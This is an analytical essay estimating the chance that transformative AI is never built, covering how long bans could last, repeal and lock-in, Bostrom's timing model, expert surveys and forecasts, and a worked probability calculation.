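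Barnett thinks better algorithms come mostly from small experiments and from ideas that researchers share online, which a ban on large training runs would not stop. Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt this: some innovations save more computing in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the measured progress in algorithms therefore came from making training runs bigger, which a ban would prevent.

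Much of the rest seems to come from better data, some of which larger models produce. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took about 3% as much computing to train. Under a ban, there would be no new large models for small ones to imitate. The high estimates also describe the fall in computing needed to match abilities that some model already has, whereas the first illegal builder of AGI would have no existing AGI to copy.

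This evidence is still thin. The transformer experiments were tiny, and the researchers extrapolated the results across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

Heninger is probably right that a ban would slow progress a great deal. But for the ban in the example to last a thousand years, hardware and algorithms together would have to improve by less than 1.2% a year. People also buy chips for games, phones and scientific work, so a ban on AI alone would not slow hardware that much. Governments would have to restrict ordinary computers as well.

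The argument about talent has also weakened since 2023, because AI systems now do research themselves and anyone with a copy could keep using them after the human researchers had left. Heninger added that politicians cannot tell the promises of AGI from the hype around other technologies. That claim is harder to defend now that most organizations use AI.

### The police-state objection

Barnett concludes that keeping a ban in place for more than a few decades would plausibly take a worldwide police state, because preventing better algorithms would require stopping people from sharing ideas. He illustrates this with a scene from Bostrom's essay on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which concerns technologies that could let almost anyone destroy civilization. In the scene, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all day. Software interprets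 the recordings and alerts officers, who can send a police unit. Barnett would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he does not think the evidence shows that it is.

Scott Alexander considers the fear that a ban could last for centuries silly. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that treaties usually fail because countries do not sign them or they do not work. He thinks many people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but only until it affects their laptops and gaming computers. In 2023 he tried an online forecasting tool that predicted the singularity, a point of runaway technological change, for 2040. The harshest limits on computing that he could enter delayed it only to 2070.

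If Alexander is right, Barnett's problem would probably cause the ban to lapse. Barnett also objected to Alexander's comparison with housing in California, because even a few exceptions would defeat a ban on AI.

Alexander answered that regulation might still slow hardware and algorithms so much that civilization loses the ability to advance before AI becomes possible on a laptop. He finds this surprising but more likely than a global police state. In the bottom row of the table above, the ban lasts 580 years. If civilization has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, there is a 44% chance that it ends before the ban fails.

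Heninger doubts that a police state would last long. An institution has to survive for a generation and then convince the next one that it is worth keeping. If the elite stops believing in it, its powers will not save it. East Germany supports his point. It lasted 41 years, although its secret police had about one full-time employee for every 180 people, which would be some 45 million worldwide. He thinks an institution with less force and more power to persuade has a better chance of lasting a thousand years.

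Religious law is probably the best evidence that a ban could last for centuries. Islam has forbidden interest on loans for about 1,400 years, and many Muslims still avoid it without anyone forcing them. But conventional banks charge interest in most Muslim-majority countries. The prohibition has lasted despite millions of violations, but a single violation might be enough to end a ban on transformative AI.

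### Repeal over a thousand years

Even if inspectors could enforce a ban, it could end for political reasons. The stops in the previous section ended at a rate of about 1.2% a year. The next table shows how much lower that rate would have to be for a ban to last for centuries.

| Yearly chance that the ban ends | Survives one 30-year generation | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
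| 1.2% | 70% | 30% | 0.0006% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A ban would have about an even chance of lasting a thousand years if each of about 33 successive generations had a 98% chance of keeping it. A single generation that changed its mind could end the ban for all later ones.

Building transformative AI after a repeal would take time, so a later government might restore the ban first. If the yearly chances of building it and of restoring the ban were both 5%, the ban would return in time after half of all repeals. That would cut the effective repeal rate from 1.2% to 0.6% a year and raise the chance of going a thousand years without transformative AI to only 0.25%.

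A ban could have a real chance of lasting forever if people became steadily less likely to repeal it. Barnett imagines a stable world government whose inhabitants come to see a world without new technology as natural and desirable over centuries. Suppose the yearly chance of repeal started at 1.2% and fell as 0.012/(1 + t/50)², where t is the number of years since the start. These yearly chances would add up to 0.6 over all time, which gives a 55% chance that nobody ever repeals the ban. Barnett does not find this future particularly plausible, and he thinks some other disaster might eventually kill everyone in it.

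Some bans have ended even after people had long been used to them. In the 1630s Japan's rulers forbade their subjects to travel abroad and excluded most foreigners. The policy lasted more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and Japan had no navy to resist them. A world government would face no foreign powers, but it could still split, and its officials would age and die.

### Lock-in

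Advanced AI could remove many of these causes of change and lead to lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that it could last indefinitely. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He called his treatment of it hand-wavy and noted that it relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. In 2022 Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman published a much fuller argument, *AGI and Lock-In*.

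They ask why institutions drift from their founders' aims, and how AGI could prevent each kind of drift:

- Founders die, and their successors want different things. AI officials would not age, and the institution could restore them from earlier copies if their values changed.
- Written rules are ambiguous in cases nobody foresaw. An institution could store whole digital minds that understood the founders' intentions and consult them when a dispute arose.
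- Soldiers and police can join a revolt. AI systems that reliably shared the institution's goals would not.
- Records decay. Digital copies can correct one another's errors.

Suppose an institution keeps 11 copies of its founding values and repairs them every year by majority vote. A bit is lost only if at least six copies have an error in it in the same year. If each copy has a 1% chance per year of an error in any given bit, the chance of losing that bit is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or 0.04% over a million years. More copies would lower it further.

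Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They assume that its builders could give AGI the goals they intended, and that most of the world's economic and military power supported it, so that no outsider could overthrow it. Nobody yet knows how to give AGI the goals its builders intend, which is the main reason campaigners want a ban.

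A government that bans transformative AI also bans AI officials and soldiers of this kind, so it gives up the strongest known means of making the ban permanent. Existing models could still help enforce the ban, for instance by interpreting the recordings in Bostrom's scene. But as long as people command the police and write the laws, the next generation can repeal it. If rulers built AGI first and used it to stop everyone else, their ban might last for millions of years, but they would already have built transformative AI themselves.

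### "Short and grim"

Whether people repeal a ban depends partly on what life without AI is like. Alexander expects that future to be "short and grim". He estimates a more than 50% chance of death or steep decline within a century without AI, and about a 20% chance of AI destroying the world. He thinks the decline would take a few generations to reach a crisis, and that a new technology would normally change the situation before then. But he knows of only two that could, AI and the genetic enhancement of people, and he thinks genetic enhancement would be even easier to ban.

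Heninger agrees that the problems are real but thinks none has close to a 50% chance of causing disaster. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at about 3% a century, and people working to prevent them already have treaties and strict laboratory rules to build on. More powerful AI might make that risk worse. Heninger also expects most people to be much richer in a hundred years without AGI, and points out that politics has gone very well over the past century, despite going badly in many countries over the past decade.

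The two percentages are hard to compare because a steep decline, unlike extinction, can be reversed. If fewer than two-fifths of Alexander's disasters were permanent, the risk of permanent disaster in a century without AI would be lower than the 20% risk he gives for building it. Ord's estimates support Heninger more clearly, since they imply a risk of about 7% for the century from everything except AI.

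At 7% a century, the risk of permanent disaster without AI reaches 20% after about three hundred years. If the danger of building AI stayed at 20% and safe AI would remove the other risks, a permanent ban would eventually be more dangerous than building it. Safety research could lower the danger of building AI in the meantime, which is a reason to wait and then lift the ban later.

### The cost of waiting

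Most people alive today would die before a century-long ban ended. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates what they would lose. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure ageing and disease. He compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and can expect another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

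(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If a good outcome added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets the danger fall as researchers learn more. Let p be the risk now and r the rate at which it falls. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The wait that gives people now alive the longest expected lives is

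t = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

and they should not wait at all if the formula gives a negative number.

| Risk now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 4 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 5 years |

Waiting is least useful when safety research is very slow or the risk is already low. Bostrom also models people who care less about distant years, or who value each extra year less than the last. These changes usually lengthen the wait, but not to centuries. He advises moving quickly until AGI is possible and then perhaps pausing briefly, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the real system to study. He adds that the calculation does not by itself support any policy.

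The model's constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population, but in the model 2.5% die every year from the start. With 0.75% in the formula, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would justify a wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The correct wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

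The 1,400-year figure is also speculative, but the simple model depends on it less than one might expect. If a safe superintelligence had only a 5% chance of giving people lives that long, and otherwise left them with 40 years, building it would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 63%.

The choice of whose lives to count matters far more. Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. In 2003 he included future generations and concluded that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

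The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes this choice in *Full speed ahead!*. The model leaves out concern for future generations, which he and many other people share. He also thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to override them for their own good, and would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built a superintelligence. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their relatives, but argues that the wish to protect one's grandchildren roughly cancels the wish to save one's parents.

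If Häggström is right about what people want, a ban would face less pressure than one would expect from Bostrom's figures. The pressure would still return with each generation, because its old and sick people would have the same reason to want the ban lifted. Better medicine would weaken this pressure, since people who expected to live much longer anyway could wait.

Bostrom also describes how a ban could continue even though everyone meant to end it. Old and sick people gain most from an early launch, but the officials who decide may usually be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades. By then, new officials of about the same age would have replaced them and would prefer to wait again. He thinks competition between countries would probably break this cycle, but he is more worried about a single international body that could set the date freely.

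## How likely each path is

Forecasters have spent decades estimating when machines will match people, but very few surveys cover whether machines ever will. Many survey questions also assume that nothing interrupts research, which excludes wars, economic collapse and sometimes bans. Anyone who wants a probability for "never" therefore has to combine separate estimates for each path.

### Surveys that allowed "never"

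At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research, the organizers asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose "never". The wording probably explains much of this, since "every other aspect" could include consciousness or a sense of humour. Only 14% answered "never" to a question about when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports these results alongside its own survey.

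In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a survey to about 550 people, including participants in two sets of conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They received 170 responses. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". It asked respondents to assume that scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption" and to give the years by which such a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

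Two people ticked "never" for the 10% chance, seven for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance. The last figure, 16.5% of the total, is easy to misread. Someone who ticked "never" there thought only that the probability would never reach 90%, and might still have considered such a machine likely. If everyone answered consistently, the responses imply these credences:

| People | Credence that such a machine will never exist |
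|---|---|
| 2 | More than 90% |
| 5 | 50% to 90% |
| 21 | 10% to 50% |
| 142 | Less than 10% |

Taking the bottom of each range gives an average of

(2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5 + 21 × 0.1) / 170 = 3.8%

and taking the top gives about 18%. Because the question ruled out major disruptions, this range mostly reflects doubts about whether the technology is possible.

Some respondents may not have taken "never" literally. About 30 people said that no research method would ever contribute to such a machine, yet only seven ticked "never" when asked when the chance of one existing would reach 50%. Most of the 30 therefore seem to have given a year. The respondents answered about a decade before ChatGPT's release, so a survey today might find less doubt.

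### Forecasts of a date

In 2016 AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question, with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2057. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, reports that the median was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in 2023. These surveys set a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's because machines had to outperform people at every task.

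The 2023 survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than its median for machines that outperform people at every task. That gap seems too large, since such machines could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues think full automation also requires companies to put the machines to work. They add that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. If wording matters that much for dates, it could easily double or halve the small percentages that people give for "never".

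The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, now surveys a regular panel. In April and May 2026 it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 performance.
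- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that transformative AI will ever be built. If it is built, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

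Multiplying the experts' figures together gives about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The remaining 20% could mean "later" or "never", since the panel's answers are compatible with both. The chance that AGI hasn't been built falls from 40% to 20% over those 35 years, which implies about a 2% chance each year that it arrives if it hasn't already. If that rate continued after 2100, the 20% would fall below 3% by 2200 and keep shrinking toward zero. If the rate instead dropped to zero in 2100, the whole 20% would be the chance that AGI is never built.

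Experts in the same survey were also asked how large AI's effects will be by 2040, a question closer to Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians are not strictly comparable, but many experts seem to think AI could transform the world before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

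Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, give earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, using a definition with four conditions. Their median forecast was once 50 years away.

The earliest dates come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's update of November 10, 2026. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates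 AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. An AI that surpassed every AI researcher might still lack the data to learn other kinds of work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and notes that a collective decision to slow down would delay it. An earlier AI Futures Project forecast was also conditional on developers "going as fast as is technically feasible", so someone could accept such forecasts and still expect a ban to prevent transformative AI.

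Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters have no record of success or failure to learn from on this subject. That cannot change for the forecast that transformative AI will never be built. Building it once would prove the forecast wrong, but nobody could confirm the forecast while civilization lasted.

### A worked estimate

Let i be the chance that transformative AI is impossible. If it is possible, a ban, a catastrophe or an economic stop could still prevent it. For each of these, let s be the chance that it stops progress before anyone builds transformative AI, and f the chance that the stop then lasts forever. Then

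P(never) = i + (1 − i) × (sum of s × f for the three kinds of stop)

Only the first stop counts, so the three cases do not overlap. A stop is permanent if it is still in force when civilization ends.

The inputs below are illustrative. They are meant to show how the calculation works, and nobody has measured any of them:

- Impossibility gets 2%, less than Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave on average, because the arguments for it are weak and AI has since done much that sceptics thought it could not.
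- A ban gets a 15% chance of coming first and a 5% chance of lasting forever.
- A catastrophe gets 1% and 20%. The 1% includes collapses from which people would recover.
- An economic stop, such as a severe funding crash or long stagnation, gets 10% and 2%.

The total is

0.02 + 0.98 × (0.15 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.02) = 0.031

or about 3.1%.

The 15% for a ban is near the bottom of Barnett's range of 10% to 50% because his restrictions need only delay the spread of advanced AI by ten years. Milder rules could limit the release of AI systems but not their development. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030.

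The 5% chance that a ban lasts forever, meaning until civilization ends, is consistent with a 2% chance each year that the ban ends and a 0.1% chance each year that civilization does. Based on the stalled technologies, the ban's yearly chance of ending could be anywhere from 0.25% to 3.5%. The ban would have a 29% chance of lasting forever at the lowest rate and a 3% chance at the highest.

Other people would choose very different inputs. The next table adds a sceptic, who thinks transformative AI may be impossible and will take a long time even if it is possible, and someone who expects a strong ban. In each pair of numbers, the first is the chance that the given stop comes first, and the second is the chance that it lasts forever.

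| Input | Worked example | Sceptic | Expects a strong ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is impossible | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Ban | 15% × 5% | 15% × 5% | 60% × 30% |
| Catastrophe | 1% × 20% | 10% × 20% | 1% × 20% |
| Economic stop | 10% × 2% | 30% × 5% | 10% × 2% |
| **Chance of "never"** | **3.1%** | **23%** | **20%** |
| The same, if stops can recur | 3.5% | 27% | 40% |

The bottom row allows for further bans after the first one ends, with the same chances each time research resumes. Including them hardly changes the answer in the worked example, but doubles it for someone who expects strong bans, because most bans that ended would be followed by another before anyone built transformative AI.

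Impossibility has the largest effect on the total in the worked example because every other path needs two things to happen, and the second is usually unlikely. Doubling the chance of impossibility to 4% raises the total from 3.1% to 5.1%. Doubling the chance of a ban raises it only to 3.9%, and doubling the chance of a catastrophe or an economic stop raises it to 3.3%. Müller and Bostrom's range of roughly 4% to 18% for impossibility would put the total between about 5% and 19%.

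How long a ban lasts is the next most important input. Varying this input from 3% to 29% raises the total from 2.8% to 6.7%, even if a ban remains unlikely. For someone who thinks a ban is probable, the total depends almost entirely on how long the ban would last.

### Why "not by 2100" is much likelier

A stop needs to last only 74 years to keep transformative AI from arriving this century. Suppose a ban begins in 2040 and has a 2% chance of ending each year. It has a 30% chance of lasting through 2100, but only a 5% chance of lasting as long as civilization does. Suppose also that a catastrophe has a 90% chance of keeping AI away until 2100, since rebuilding takes so long, and that an economic stop has a 20% chance. With the other inputs from the worked example, the chance of impossibility or a stop that lasts past 2100 is

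0.02 + 0.98 × (0.15 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.093

There is also a small chance that researchers will still be trying without success in 2100. If the yearly chance of success is 5%, adding this chance brings the total to about 10%, roughly three times the chance of "never".

An older estimate shows the same effect at two dates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, five of which consisted of avoiding some event that would derail progress. They put the chance of success at 0.4% by 2043 and 41% by 2100. Their figures imply these chances that each event causes the world to miss the deadline:

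| Event | Deadline of 2043 | Deadline of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation by people | 30% | 10% |
| Delay caused by early AGIs | 10% | 5% |
| War | 30% | 10% |
| Pandemic | 10% | 5% |
| Economic depression | 5% | 2% |
| At least one of them | 62% | 28% |

A war or pandemic is more likely to happen before 2100 than before 2043, but it is less likely to prevent transformative AI from being built by the later date. Chip factories destroyed in 2035 might take a decade to replace, which could easily delay the technology past 2043 but would have little effect on whether it is built by 2100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that over the longer period, a disaster matters only if it leaves people durably unable or unwilling to build the technology. The later the deadline, the longer that inability or unwillingness must last, and for the technology never to be built, it must last indefinitely.

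### Why short timelines leave little time for a stop

The worked example roughly matches yearly chances of 5% for AI, 1% for a ban, 0.7% for an economic stop and 0.07% for a catastrophe. The chance that one event comes first is its yearly chance divided by the sum of all four. For a ban, this is 1/6.77, or about 15%.

The next table changes only the rate for AI. The rates attributed to forecasters are rough conversions from the dates they gave, and their definitions of AI differ.

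| Yearly chance of AI | Roughly whose forecast | Ban comes first | Economic stop | Catastrophe | Chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Expert panel | 27% | 19% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 5% | Worked example | 15% | 10% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 10% | Metaculus | 8% | 6% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 50% | AI Futures Project | 2% | 1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

If the chance of building transformative AI is 50% a year, nearly all of the probability of "never" comes from the 2% assigned to its being impossible. That 2% should also be lower, because anyone who expects success within a year or two must already think transformative AI is almost certainly possible.

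The table assumes that a ban is equally likely each year however close AI seems, which is doubtful. Lifland and colleagues respond to their short timelines by calling for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expect the risks of regulation and war to rise when AGI seems near, because people will fear for their jobs and rival states for their power. If the yearly chance of a ban rose to 10%, matching that of AI, a ban would come first 48% of the time, and the chance of "never" would be about 4.5%. Short timelines therefore reduce that chance only if governments don't react to them.

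### How the paths affect one another

A war could lead to a ban. If a war over Taiwan destroyed many of the world's advanced chip factories, governments might take control of the remaining chips and keep it after the war. Inspectors would also have fewer chips to monitor. But a war could also make a ban less likely, because governments at war are unlikely to admit foreign inspectors and have an urgent reason to develop military AI.

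A financial crash could make a ban easier to pass. AI companies would have less money for lobbying, and fewer workers and investors would depend on them. Governments that no longer expected AI to produce economic growth would also give up less by banning it. But voters might lose interest in banning a technology that seemed to have failed. A crash might also coincide with a war or a pandemic. 80,000 Hours (2025) lists a recession, another pandemic and a great-power war as events that could each stall AI progress.

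The formula counts only the first stop, so a second one affects the answer mainly by making the first last longer. Suppose a third of bans coincided with long economic stagnation. Chips would improve slowly, few people could afford an illegal project, and the ban might have a 20% chance of lasting forever instead of 5%. The contribution from bans would then be

0.10 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 1.5%

which is twice the original 0.75%, and the total would rise from 3.1% to 3.9%.

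Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when one step makes the next more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recall that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him an even chance of clearing each, which made his chance of winning about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than he first seemed, and so more likely to clear the sixth.

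Bans may work in a similar way. Suppose there is an even chance that the public will turn out to be only mildly afraid of AI, in which case a ban has a 5% chance of being passed first and a 1% chance of lasting forever. If the public is very afraid, the chances are 25% and 9%. The averages are the same 15% and 5% as in the worked example, and multiplying them gives 0.75%. But the correct answer is

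(0.05 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09) / 2 = 1.15%

because most bans would be passed by a frightened public, which would also be slower to repeal them. The chance that a ban lasts should therefore describe the kind of world that would pass one, where people may be much more afraid of AI than they are today.
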